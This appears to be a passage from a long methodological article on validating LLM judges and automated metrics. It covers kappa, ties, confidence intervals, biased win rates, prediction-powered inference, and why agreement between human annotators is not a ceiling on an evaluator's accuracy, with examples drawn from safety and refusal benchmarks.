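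The two LLM judges in *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, show the same effect in real data. On legitimate research requests, they gave the same verdict on 99.0% of responses, with a kappa of 0.820. On the most covert requests for help with misconduct, they agreed less often (96.7%), but kappa was higher (0.919). Models helped with nearly all the legitimate requests, so the judges would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance. On the covert requests, models refused 28.3% of the time, so chance agreement was lower, at about 59%.

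Kappas from test sets with different balances of labels are therefore not comparable, and neither are the grades many papers attach to them, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the match rate for each label separately. The evaluator that flagged 16 responses matched the human labels on 80% of unsafe responses and 91% of safe ones.

Class balance matters less when an evaluator picks the better of two responses presented in random order. Each position then holds the better response about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.60.

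### Ties

As on MT-Bench, dropping ties can raise an evaluator's accuracy by more than ten points. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) studied whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. Models were given harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, then compared each model's response with that of a copy with its refusal behaviour removed. To check the judge, three volunteers, each a native speaker of English, Korean or Chinese, labelled nearly 100 pairs in their own language. They could pick either response or call a tie.

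| Language | Pairs | Accuracy with ties | Kappa with ties | Pairs without a tie | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 77.6% | 0.657 | 57 | 93.0% |
| Korean | 98 | 76.5% | 0.627 | 74 | 87.8% |
| Chinese | 96 | 77.1% | 0.646 | 67 | 89.6% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the judge and the annotators disagree about where a tie begins, but not about which response is better. The counts mostly support this. The two disagreed on 67 of 292 verdicts, and only 20 of those disagreements reversed the winner. The other 47 paired a tie with a win. The paper says that in these cases both sides agree on which response is better and differ on whether the gap is large enough for a clear win, but the labels cannot confirm this because a tie does not indicate a preference.

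The judge and the annotators often disagreed about ties. In the same counts, at least one side called a tie on 94 pairs, but both did on only 47 of them. This judge would be unreliable for a developer who wanted to know when two responses are equally good.

Dropping ties also lets the evaluator influence which pairs it is tested on. The 198 remaining pairs are those on which both the annotator and the judge named a winner. An evaluator that called a tie whenever it was unsure would be scored only on easy pairs and could get close to 100%. A reward model almost never produces a tie, so it can't raise its score this way. In English, where accuracy without ties was highest, dropping ties also removed the largest share of pairs, 41 out of 98. Accuracy without ties therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of pairs that remained.

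Even the accuracies with ties may be slightly flattering, since the team left out a few pairs that it considered inherently ambiguous.

### Easy and hard items

The mix of easy and hard items affects the average in the same way. *SciIntBench* presents each research scenario in five versions. One is a legitimate request, and the other four ask for help with misconduct, more or less openly. The annotators labelled about 200 responses to each version:

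| Version of the request | All three annotators agreed | GPT-5.5 matched the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Legitimate | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.870 |

As a judge, GPT-5.5 was 90.8% accurate overall, but 44 of its 92 errors were on covert requests, which made up a fifth of the sample. Its accuracy would have been 94.9% if 60% of the sample had been legitimate requests and 10% had come from each of the other versions. It would have fallen to 84.2% if covert requests had made up the 60% instead.

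The judge did very well on the most covert requests, so difficulty does not rise steadily with concealment here. The reason may lie in how the prompts are worded. The two versions with low agreement tend to ask for advice, such as whether an action is acceptable or how to present an unfinished experiment. A response can give some of that advice and warn against the rest, which makes it hard to classify. The overt and most covert versions ask for a finished product, such as a row of a results table, which a model either writes or does not.

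The breakdown also shows which of the benchmark's results are more reliable. Its main finding is that models fail to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, and the judge agreed with the annotators on 96.5% of the responses to these requests. The 45.4% refusal rate on covert requests is less reliable, because the judge disagreed with the annotators on more than one in five of those responses.

Pooling the five versions probably inflates kappa too. The overall figure of 0.857 implies a chance agreement of about 36%, which is too low for a choice between two labels that people and the judge use at similar rates. That percentage is consistent with a calculation that treats "helpful" answers to legitimate requests as a separate label from "compliance" with improper ones. The judge's template already tells it which kind of request it is grading, so the separate labels raise kappa for a distinction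 the judge never has to make. With a single choice between answering and refusing, kappa would be closer to 0.81.

Preference data vary in difficulty too, as GPT-4's results for similar and dissimilar models on MT-Bench showed.

### Sampling error

Even with a fixed mix of items, an accuracy measured on a sample is uncertain. If the items are independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

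accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

For an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is 72% to 88% on 100 items and 77.5% to 82.5% on 1,000 items. Using ten times as many items only narrows the interval to about a third of its width.

Many validation studies use around 100 items, and their subgroups are smaller still. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, the judge's accuracy was 93.0% on 57 English pairs and 87.8% on 74 Korean pairs. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with a method that works better near 100%, run from 83% to 97% for English and from 78% to 93% for Korean, so the data do not establish that the judge is better in English.

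Small differences between evaluators need the same caution. Suppose one evaluator scores 84% and another 80% on the same 100 items, and they disagree on only ten. The higher-scoring one was right on seven of the ten and the other on three. A fair coin tossed ten times gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. The roughly 3,000 human votes in the MT-Bench study concern answers to only 80 questions. An evaluator that misunderstands one question may get dozens of votes wrong, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 3,000 independent items.

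### From single verdicts to win rates

Developers often care less about single verdicts than about which of two systems is better. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which one system's response beats the other's. Suppose that people prefer system X to system Y on a share *p* of prompts. When people prefer X, the metric agrees with probability *a*, and when they prefer Y, it agrees with probability *b*. The metric then credits X with a win in two situations: when people prefer X and it agrees, and when people prefer Y and it is wrong. Leaving ties aside, X's measured win rate is

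*w* = *ap* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)

while the metric's accuracy is *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*). Errors in favour of Y lower the accuracy just as much as errors in favour of X, but they move the win rate in opposite directions.

Let *p* be 0.45, so that people slightly prefer Y. The table compares two metrics on 2,000 prompts. The unbiased one has *a* = *b* = 0.70. The biased one has *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.677, perhaps because it rewards X's style.

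| | Unbiased metric | Biased metric |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for X where people prefer X (900 prompts) | 630 | 855 |
| Wins for X where people prefer Y (1,100 prompts) | 330 | 355 |
| Measured win rate of X | 48% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |

The metric with 70% accuracy ranks systems X and Y correctly because its 600 errors are unbiased. The metric with 80% accuracy makes only 400 errors, but it is biased: 355 of them favour X and 45 favour Y, so it ranks the systems in the wrong order.

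Unbiased errors still have a cost. With *a* = *b*, the formula simplifies to

*w* − 0.5 = (2*a* − 1)(*p* − 0.5)

so a metric of 70% accuracy shrinks the distance from an even split to 40% of its true size. Here it turns a lead of ten points for Y into one of four. Detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about six times as many prompts. Running an automated metric on more prompts is cheap, however, whereas no number of extra prompts would correct the biased metric.

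Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the true verdicts at a rate *r*, its estimate of a system's score can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. A judge with 80% accuracy is therefore guaranteed to pick the right winner in a head-to-head comparison only if people prefer one system on more than 70% of prompts. When the judge scores systems separately, it may overrate one and underrate another, so the true scores have to differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), or 40 points. The leading models often differ by only a few points, and a guarantee at a gap of two points would require 99% agreement on every model's outputs.

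These are worst cases, but Dorner and colleagues also describe a natural way for a ranking to go wrong. Imagine 100 true-or-false questions and a judge that grades models against its own answers, of which 80 are right. One model answers those 80 correctly and 5 more. It makes the same mistakes as the judge on the last 15, so the judge gives it 95 when it got only 85 right. A better model answers the same 80 correctly and 15 more. The judge marks those 15 as wrong and gives it 85 when it got 95 right. If every model in a group gets right everything the judge gets right, the judge ranks the group in exactly the reverse order.

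Real models do not improve so neatly. Dorner and colleagues graded the ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using answers from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the test. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not reversed.

The multilingual study shows how much the direction of errors can matter. In one of its checks, the safety-trained models won 68.4% of comparisons in English and 55.7% in Korean, a gap of about 13 points. The judge disagreed with the Korean annotator on 23 of 98 pairs, with 9 reversals and 14 disputes over ties. If a tie counts as half a win and all 23 errors favoured the same side, the Korean win rate would be off by 16 points, enough to account for the whole gap. Errors that all go one way are unlikely, and a second judge, GPT-5.2, found a similar gap of 10.5 points. But two judges can share a bias, and the published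 agreement figures do not include how many errors favoured each side, which would settle the matter.

### Ranking many systems

Automated rankings can still match human ones closely when the systems differ enough. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 12 language models as judges to rank 18 systems. They compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's July 2024 ranking, which is based on human votes. The systems answered 805 prompts from Alpaca Eval and 500 from Arena Hard, a set of user questions filtered for difficulty.

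When the judges picked the better of two responses on Arena Hard, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, but only 0.28 for Llama-2-7B, a small, older model. The correlation also depended on the prompts. Qwen-2.5-72B's ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking on Arena Hard but less than 0.5 on Alpaca Eval, with the same systems and judging procedure.

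How a developer turns verdicts into a ranking also matters. When Llama-3.1-70B scored single responses on Alpaca Eval, ranking the systems by average score gave a correlation of 0.56. Comparing the same scores prompt by prompt and counting wins raised it to 0.88. Gao and colleagues found that some judges give nearly the same score to almost everything. Small differences between responses to the same prompt are still informative, but averaging over all prompts largely obscures them. Giving judges a five-point scale with a tie in the middle generally worked worse than making them choose a winner.

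The correlations are high largely because many pairs of systems are easy to order. Gao and colleagues recalculated the results for systems with similar human ratings, leaving out pairs that the human votes could not separate. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Nearly every judge did much worse on these close pairs. For GPT-4o on Alpaca Eval, tau fell by 0.25 among systems within about 40 rating points of each other. Its tau over all pairs was a little above 0.7, so it ordered roughly 86% of all pairs correctly but only about three-quarters of the close ones. On the rating scale that Chatbot Arena uses, a 40-point gap means that people prefer the stronger system about 56% of the time, which is close to the invented example of X and Y. Developers face comparisons like this whenever they test a new version of a model against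 the previous one.

Gao and colleagues also asked whether accuracy on single items is a good way to choose a judge for ranking systems. They first ordered the judges by their accuracy on AlpacaFarm's human preference labels, which cover 22 systems. They then ranked the systems, once from the same labels and once from each judge's verdicts, and ordered the judges by how closely their rankings matched the human one. The two orders differed substantially, as one would expect if some judges make many errors that cancel out over a whole system and others make fewer errors that do not. Ordering the judges by how well they ranked systems gave very similar results on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, although the prompts and systems were different. The judges and systems all date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison between the two ways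 of choosing a judge does not depend on any model being new.

### Correcting a win rate

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true win rate from the measured one. Multiplying out the formula for *w* gives

*w* = (1 − *b*) + (*a* + *b* − 1)*p*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*w* − 1 + *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

For the biased metric, this is (0.605 − 1 + 0.677) / (0.95 + 0.677 − 1) = 0.282 / 0.627 ≈ 0.45. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

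The formula fails when *a* + *b* = 1. The metric is then as likely to pick X when people prefer Y as when they prefer X, so its verdicts contain no information about people's preferences. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the division magnifies errors in the inputs. With *a* = *b* = 0.55, an error of one point in *w* becomes an error of ten points in *p*.

Estimating *a* and *b* requires human labels, and a small sample can make the correction pointless. Suppose a developer collects human labels on 100 prompts, with X preferred on 45 and Y on 55, and uses them to estimate the biased metric's *a* and *b*. Even if the metric then runs on an unlimited number of prompts, the corrected win rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. Counting the 100 human labels without using the metric gives a margin of about 10 points.

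The correction can also make the estimate worse if *a* and *b* come from a different pair of systems. Suppose the developer replaces X with a new system, Z, and the metric is not biased toward Z. People prefer Z to Y on 45% of prompts, and the metric now has *a* = *b* = 0.80. It gives Z a win rate of 47%, which is nearly right. Correcting this with the old values of *a* and *b* yields 23%. With those old values, a measured win rate below 1 − *b* or above *a* would expose the mistake, because the corrected rate would be below 0% or above 100%. Here 47% lies between those limits, so nothing would alert the developer.

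Error rates can also vary within a single comparison, for example between mathematics questions and requests for advice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the evaluation set. Its method includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate, and an extended version lets these rates differ between groups of outputs.

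### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach is to measure the metric's bias directly on the systems under comparison. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small random sample of human labels with a large number of automated verdicts. Count a win for X as 1 and a win for Y as 0. The estimate is

estimated win rate = average metric verdict on the unlabelled prompts + average of (human label − metric verdict) on the labelled prompts

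Suppose the biased metric gives X a win rate of 60.5% on 10,000 unlabelled prompts. People label another 200 prompts and prefer X on 94 of them, while the metric picks X on 125. The metric overstates X's win rate on the labelled prompts by 31/200, or 15.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 60.5 − 15.5, or 45%. The human labels alone would have given 47%. The corrected estimate is lower because the metric picked X on 62.5% of the labelled prompts but only 60.5% of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample contained slightly too many prompts that suit X.

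On average over many samples, the estimate equals the true win rate, however biased the metric is. Its precision depends on how much the difference between label and verdict varies from prompt to prompt. If the verdicts track the labels poorly, subtracting them adds more noise than it removes, and the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. Later versions of the method avoid this by taking a weighted average of the combined estimate and the plain average of the human labels. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the human labels alone.

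The table gives the 95% margins of error for both metrics from the earlier example, with 200 human labels and 10,000 automated verdicts:

| Method | Unbiased metric, 70% accurate | Biased metric, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | ±7.6 points | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±6.3 points | ±5.3 points |

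The biased metric ranked the systems wrongly when used alone, but it is more useful than the unbiased one when combined with human labels. The method uses the labels to estimate the biased metric's average error and subtract it, but it cannot remove the unbiased metric's scattered errors in this way. The gain is still modest, since 200 labels combined with the biased metric at the best weight give an estimate about as precise as 330 labels alone.

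Dorner and colleagues show that such gains have a general limit. Even with an unlimited number of automated verdicts, the method multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the labels and the verdicts. This correlation depends on the balance of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge's accuracy. With a judge that recognises 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, 100 human labels can be equivalent to at most 278 if the model being graded answers half of all questions correctly, but to at most 164 if it answers 90% correctly. In the second case, the judge's errors are as common as the wrong answers it is supposed to find.

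Their main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the new model it grades, no method that removes the judge's bias can save more than half of the human labels. For example, a developer needs about 680 human labels to estimate a success rate of about 80% to within three percentage points without a judge, and at least 340 with such a judge. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for judges that give graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

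In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found that using a model as a judge reduced the number of labels needed by more than half. The exceptions came from using the strongest models of 2024 to judge much weaker ones. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models developers most want to test, and the theorem depends only on which of the two is more accurate.

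## Whether agreement between annotators sets a ceiling

Many developers treat agreement between human annotators as a ceiling, the highest accuracy any evaluator could reach against a set of labels. They reason that a program cannot match one person's labels better than a second person would. The idea is older than LLM judges. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of programs that find noun phrases, compared seven annotators with a reference annotation of 100 sentences. The annotators scored between 84 and 93 out of 100, and the paper treats such scores as an upper bound for any system trained on their work. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), by Igor Mozetič and colleagues, tested a classifier on tweets in 13 languages. Its main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound for the classifier. On Albanian and Spanish tweets, the classifier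 barely beat chance but came very close to the agreement between annotators.

Human–human agreement is the lowest value that the ceiling on an evaluator's accuracy can take, so the claim that it sets the ceiling is mathematically wrong. With two possible labels, the ceiling can be up to 12.5 percentage points higher.

### A perfect evaluator and two imperfect annotators

Suppose two annotators each pick the better of two responses 90% of the time and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time. An evaluator that always picks the better response matches an annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is 90% of the time. This rate is higher than the agreement between the annotators because only one person's errors reduce it.

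An evaluator that is right with probability *q*, and whose errors are also independent, matches one annotator with probability

0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*

Suppose annotators label binary items correctly with probability *q* = 0.9, and all errors, including the evaluator's, are independent. Two annotators then agree on 82% of items on average. An evaluator that agrees with an annotator at the same rate is as accurate as one annotator, who is wrong on one item in ten. A developer who stopped improving the evaluator at that point would leave it with that error rate.

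### The ceiling for items of mixed difficulty

Real items are not all equally hard. For any item with two possible labels, let *m* be the share of potential annotators on the majority side, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Two annotators drawn at random both take the majority side with probability *m*² and both take the minority side with probability (1 − *m*)². Adding these and averaging over items, which E[ ] denotes, gives the human–human agreement:

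*A* = E[1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*)]

An evaluator cannot know which annotator will supply the label. Its best strategy is to choose the majority side on every item, which matches a randomly drawn label with probability *m*. The ceiling is therefore

*C* = E[*m*]

On a single item, the difference between the two quantities is

*m* − [1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*)] = (1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1)

Neither factor can be negative, so *C* is never below *A*. The two are equal only if *m* is 1 or 0.5, so human–human agreement is the true ceiling only when annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every item.

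To find the upper limit, let *d* = 2*m* − 1, the majority's lead over the minority. Substituting gives *A* = (1 + E[*d*²])/2 and *C* = (1 + E[*d*])/2. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so E[*d*] is at most √E[*d*²], which equals √(2*A* − 1). Together, the two limits are

*A* ≤ *C* ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

The ceiling reaches the upper limit when every item has the same split.

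| Human–human agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 82% | 82% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 95% | 97.4% |

Two test sets with 82% agreement show the extremes. In one, annotators split 90 to 10 on every item, and the ceiling is 90%. In the other, they are unanimous on 64% of items and evenly divided on the remaining 36%, and the ceiling is 82%. (An even split need not involve any error, since both responses may be defensible.)

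A developer cannot tell these two sets apart with three annotators per item. All three would agree on 73% of items in either set, because the chance that three people agree, 1 − 3*m*(1 − *m*), depends only on *m*(1 − *m*), as does the chance that two agree. Four annotators would reveal the difference, because they would split two against two on about 5% of items in the first set and 13.5% in the second.

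The formula applies directly to the first *EUDAIMONIA* validation study because the label on each response had only two options. Human–human agreement was 88.9%, which puts the ceiling between 88.9% and 94.1%, ignoring sampling error. The judge scored 86.7%, so it had about 2 to 7 points of room for improvement.

With three or more possible labels, such as a win for either response or a tie, the ceiling still cannot be lower than human–human agreement, *A*. Its upper limit is √*A*, which is looser than the limit with two labels.

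### Majority votes

A majority vote removes some of the annotators' errors and so raises the ceiling. If three annotators are each independently right 90% of the time, their majority is right when all three are (72.9%) or exactly two are (24.3%), for a total of 97.2%. With five annotators, the figure is 99.1%. A perfect evaluator would match the majority label at those rates.

Extra votes help much less when the population is almost evenly divided. If 60% of potential annotators favour one response, an evaluator that picks it matches the majority of three 64.8% of the time and the majority of five 68.3% of the time. If the population is evenly split, the majority of any odd number of annotators is equally likely to favour either response, so the test set with 36% evenly divided items would keep a ceiling of 82% however many annotators the developer hired.

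Majority votes also make it easy to compare the wrong numbers. In the table, every annotator and the evaluator are right on 90% of items, with independent errors:

| Comparison | Share of items that match |
|---|---|
| One annotator and another | 82% |
| The evaluator and one annotator | 82% |
| The evaluator and a majority of three | 87.8% |
| One annotator and a majority that includes that annotator's vote | 91% |

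A developer who compared the third figure with the first would conclude that the evaluator is more accurate than the annotators, although they are equally accurate. An evaluator that matched the majority label on 82% of items would look equal to the annotators but be right on only 84% of items. Comparing the third figure with the fourth makes the evaluator look worse than the annotators, because each annotator's own label counts toward the majority.

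In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison for their Universal Verifier, which uses a language model to decide whether an AI agent completed a task on a website. On 106 recorded attempts, the verifier had a kappa of 0.58 with the human labels of success or failure, while pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.53 to 0.57. The researchers conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But each label was a majority vote, with a third annotator to break ties, so the verifier may be somewhat less accurate than a single annotator.

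### Labels that are not independent

The derivation assumes that the annotators for each item are drawn independently from the same population, and that the evaluator has no information about who supplied the label. If annotators share errors, an evaluator can reach the ceiling only by copying them. Suppose every annotator picks the wrong response on the same 10% of items, perhaps because it sounds more confident, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the rest. Annotators then agree on 83.8% of items, and the ceiling is 91%. But an evaluator that always picks the better response scores only 81%, which is below the agreement between annotators.

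An evaluator can also exceed the formula's ceiling by learning the habits of the particular people who supplied the labels. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports this for models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found 82% to 88% agreement between experts, but the models scored above that range on TUAB, a standard dataset. The paper attributes this to TUAB's labels coming from one team, whose judgment a model could learn to replicate. On a second dataset, where the paper says the usual limit should roughly hold, the models only approached the upper end of the range. The same can happen when a developer trains a reward model on one group's preferences and tests it on more labels from the same group.

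Labels also stop being independent if annotators see the evaluator's verdict. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge each attempt alone and then again after reading the verifier's assessment. The verifier's kappa with their outcome labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63. About 17% of the judgments flipped, nearly all from success to failure after the verifier reported a problem. Some flips were probably corrections, since failures in a long recording are easy to miss, but people may also defer to a detailed explanation. Agreement with the second-round labels is therefore weak evidence that the verifier independently matches human judgment.

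### Simulated annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the claim by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In their first experiment, each item was a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and annotators were more likely to label higher numbers positive. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The team trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the training labels and compared its predictions with each annotator's test labels. They repeated this 100 times.

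On average, the model had a kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, who had a kappa of 0.16 with each other. The formulas above predict nearly the same result for this distribution of items, with a human–human agreement of 58.7% (kappa 0.17) and a ceiling of 67.5% (kappa 0.35). The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one by chance.

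In the second experiment, the team made the annotators more realistic by varying their thresholds for a positive label and the consistency of their judgments, and by letting them use a second number that was not given to the model. In some runs, the team also added randomness to the model's predictions. The model beat human–human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model's predictions included some randomness. In the eighth, the annotators were highly consistent and had identical thresholds, and the hidden number had the largest influence tested.

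The model's lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds. If one annotator is lenient and the other strict, a model trained on both learns a threshold in between, so it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The model was also ahead in the case that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a human–human kappa of 0.61, small differences between the annotators and a mild influence from the hidden number.

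These simulations show that a model can exceed the supposed ceiling, but not how often real evaluators do. The simulated models were trained on the annotators' own labels and had all or most of the information the annotators used. An LLM judge may not have been trained on such labels, and it may miss something that people notice or apply a different standard. However, Richie and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that scored above human–human agreement on tasks such as detecting deception.

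They also argue that believing in the ceiling leads to unnecessary work. In 2015, researchers collected a new set of word-similarity ratings, SimLex-999, because programs had reached the level of agreement between humans on the existing sets. If that agreement was not the limit, the older ratings could still have separated better programs from worse ones.

### What the yardstick is good for

Low agreement between annotators still suggests that accuracy will be low. Across the 100 runs of the first simulation, the annotators' agreement with each other correlated at 0.48 with the model's agreement with them. The formula also rules out high scores when agreement is poor. If annotators agree on 62.5% of items, for instance, no evaluator can be expected to match a randomly drawn annotator on more than 75%.

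Human–human agreement is also the natural comparison for a developer deciding whether to use an automated evaluator instead of hiring another annotator. The evaluator only needs to do the job about as well as that person would. The level of human–human agreement is therefore good enough for this purpose, even if a better evaluator is possible.

### Translation metrics that outrank people

Automatic evaluators of machine translation have been at this level for several years. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several groups of people had scored the same translations. They treated one group's scores as the reference and ranked the other groups alongside automatic metrics. The reference scores came from MQM, a detailed procedure that relies on experienced annotators. They kept only the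 sentences for which no person had contributed to more than one set of human scores, because overlap would have inflated the agreement between people.

One measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often an evaluator orders two translations of the same text the same way as the reference, with an adjustment for ties. The table gives the best human result and a leading metric's result on four of the seven test sets.

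| Test set | Best human group | Leading metric |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| English to German, 2022 | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| English to German, 2023 | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 63.8% | 69.2% |

The human group in the last row used a simpler procedure than the reference group, which probably lowered its score. In the other three rows, the best human group used the same procedure as the reference group. When Proietti and colleagues measured how well evaluators ranked whole translation systems instead of single translations, people did better, but the leading metrics were often statistically tied with them.

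The team nevertheless does not claim human parity. The pairwise measure seems to favour evaluators that give finely graded scores, as metrics do, over people who use a few fixed levels. Some of the human scores may be poor. On the 2023 German set, with only 145 usable segments, most human groups ranked no higher than BLEU, an old formula based on word overlap. The translations may also be too similar for the test to be demanding. On the Spanish set, a metric that assesses only fluency matched the human group at ranking systems and beat it at ranking single translations.

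Proietti and colleagues' most serious objection is that a higher rank may only reflect a closer match to the reference group's habits. They cite a metric whose developers reached exceptionally high agreement by explicitly fitting it to the individual raters. Like the simulated model, metrics can also outrank people because they apply one standard consistently while each person adds some noise. This consistency would be an advantage, but the rankings alone cannot distinguish it from imitation of the reference group. Further gains in rank are equally ambiguous, so they propose harder test sets and several annotations per translation to let developers measure progress again.

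### Tests for replacing an annotator

Several groups have turned the comparison with human annotators into a formal test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose the alt-test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They require at least three annotators and recommend labelling 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether more of the remaining annotators agree with the LLM or with the person left out. The LLM's advantage probability is the share of items on which it does at least as well as that person. The person's advantage probability is calculated the same way with the roles reversed, so ties count for both.

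Suppose the LLM and one annotator tie on 70 of 100 items, the LLM does better on 14, and the annotator does better on 16. Their advantage probabilities are 0.84 and 0.86. The test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the annotator's figure because human labels cost more. With an allowance of 0.15, the LLM passes because its 0.84 is significantly above 0.71 (p is about 0.01 before correcting for multiple tests). With an allowance of 0.05, it fails because 0.84 is not significantly above 0.81 (p is about 0.29). Passing with a large allowance therefore shows that the LLM is not much worse than a person, but it may still be worse.

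The test repeats this for each annotator and corrects for the number of comparisons. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the LLM succeeds, and the LLM passes if the rate is at least 0.5. With three annotators, it has to succeed against two. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six LLMs with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one LLM passed on nine of them. This count is lenient because each dataset needs only one successful combination of model and prompt. A developer who tries many combinations should check the best one on new items.

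Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers to questions, mostly about documents. Three experts had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a correct answer. To pass, a judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Correlation alone would let through a judge that scored every answer too low by the same amount, so the team also calculated each judge's average kappa with the three experts. A judge was "human-like" if that average was within one standard deviation of the average kappa between experts, which the paper gives as 0.801, and "super-consistent" if it was above that range. Twenty-seven judges passed, 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent.

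The width of the range is uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of experts. The range also widens when some pairs of experts agree much better than others, which makes the test easier to pass. The published results are not fully consistent with the 0.801 baseline. One judge has a kappa of 0.780 and is listed as 0.04 standard deviations below the human average, which would put that average at about 0.78. The other results suggest a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03. If the range were centered on 0.801 with that standard deviation, at least four of the judges that passed would fall outside it.

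Han and colleagues write that super-consistent judges may be more reliable than people or may oversimplify difficult cases. The first possibility would not be surprising, since the derivation above shows that a judge that always sided with the majority of experts would score above human–human agreement. But the highest kappa among the four judges was 0.813, too close to the human–human kappa of 0.801 to support either explanation.

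Both tests need the same people to label every item, which is often impossible when many annotators each label only a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It resamples the items many times and draws a panel of several human labels for each. It then replaces one label on each panel with the LLM's and compares agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but can handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

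The LLM passes if, with 95% confidence, the mixed panels' agreement is no more than a set margin below human agreement. By default, the margin is a tenth of the difference between human agreement and 1, adjusted for the size of the panel. Before that adjustment, the margin is 0.01 if human agreement is 0.90 and 0.08 if it is 0.20. A pass is therefore a weaker result on tasks where people disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be no shared judgment for the LLM to preserve.

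The study tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 LLM-dataset combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt, and the outcome depended mainly on the dataset. In many of the passing cases, adding the LLM raised the panel's agreement, as one would expect from a good evaluator. If annotators are each right 90% of the time, the average agreement between pairs on a panel of three is 82%, and replacing one of them with a perfect evaluator raises it to 87.3%. But an LLM can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators who share a different view, so the researchers offer a version of the test that tests each group of annotators separately.

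### Parity when annotators barely agree

Matching human–human agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when that agreement is low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) introduces a benchmark of whether models abandon a position when users challenge it with philosophical arguments, such as that no one can know anything. GPT-4o judged whether each model held its position, gave it up partly or gave it up fully, and the main result merges the last two categories. Two people labelled 30 of the responses. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and the judge's kappas with them ranged from 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha take this as a sign that the errors come mainly from ambiguous cases near the boundary and not from a systematic failure of the judge.

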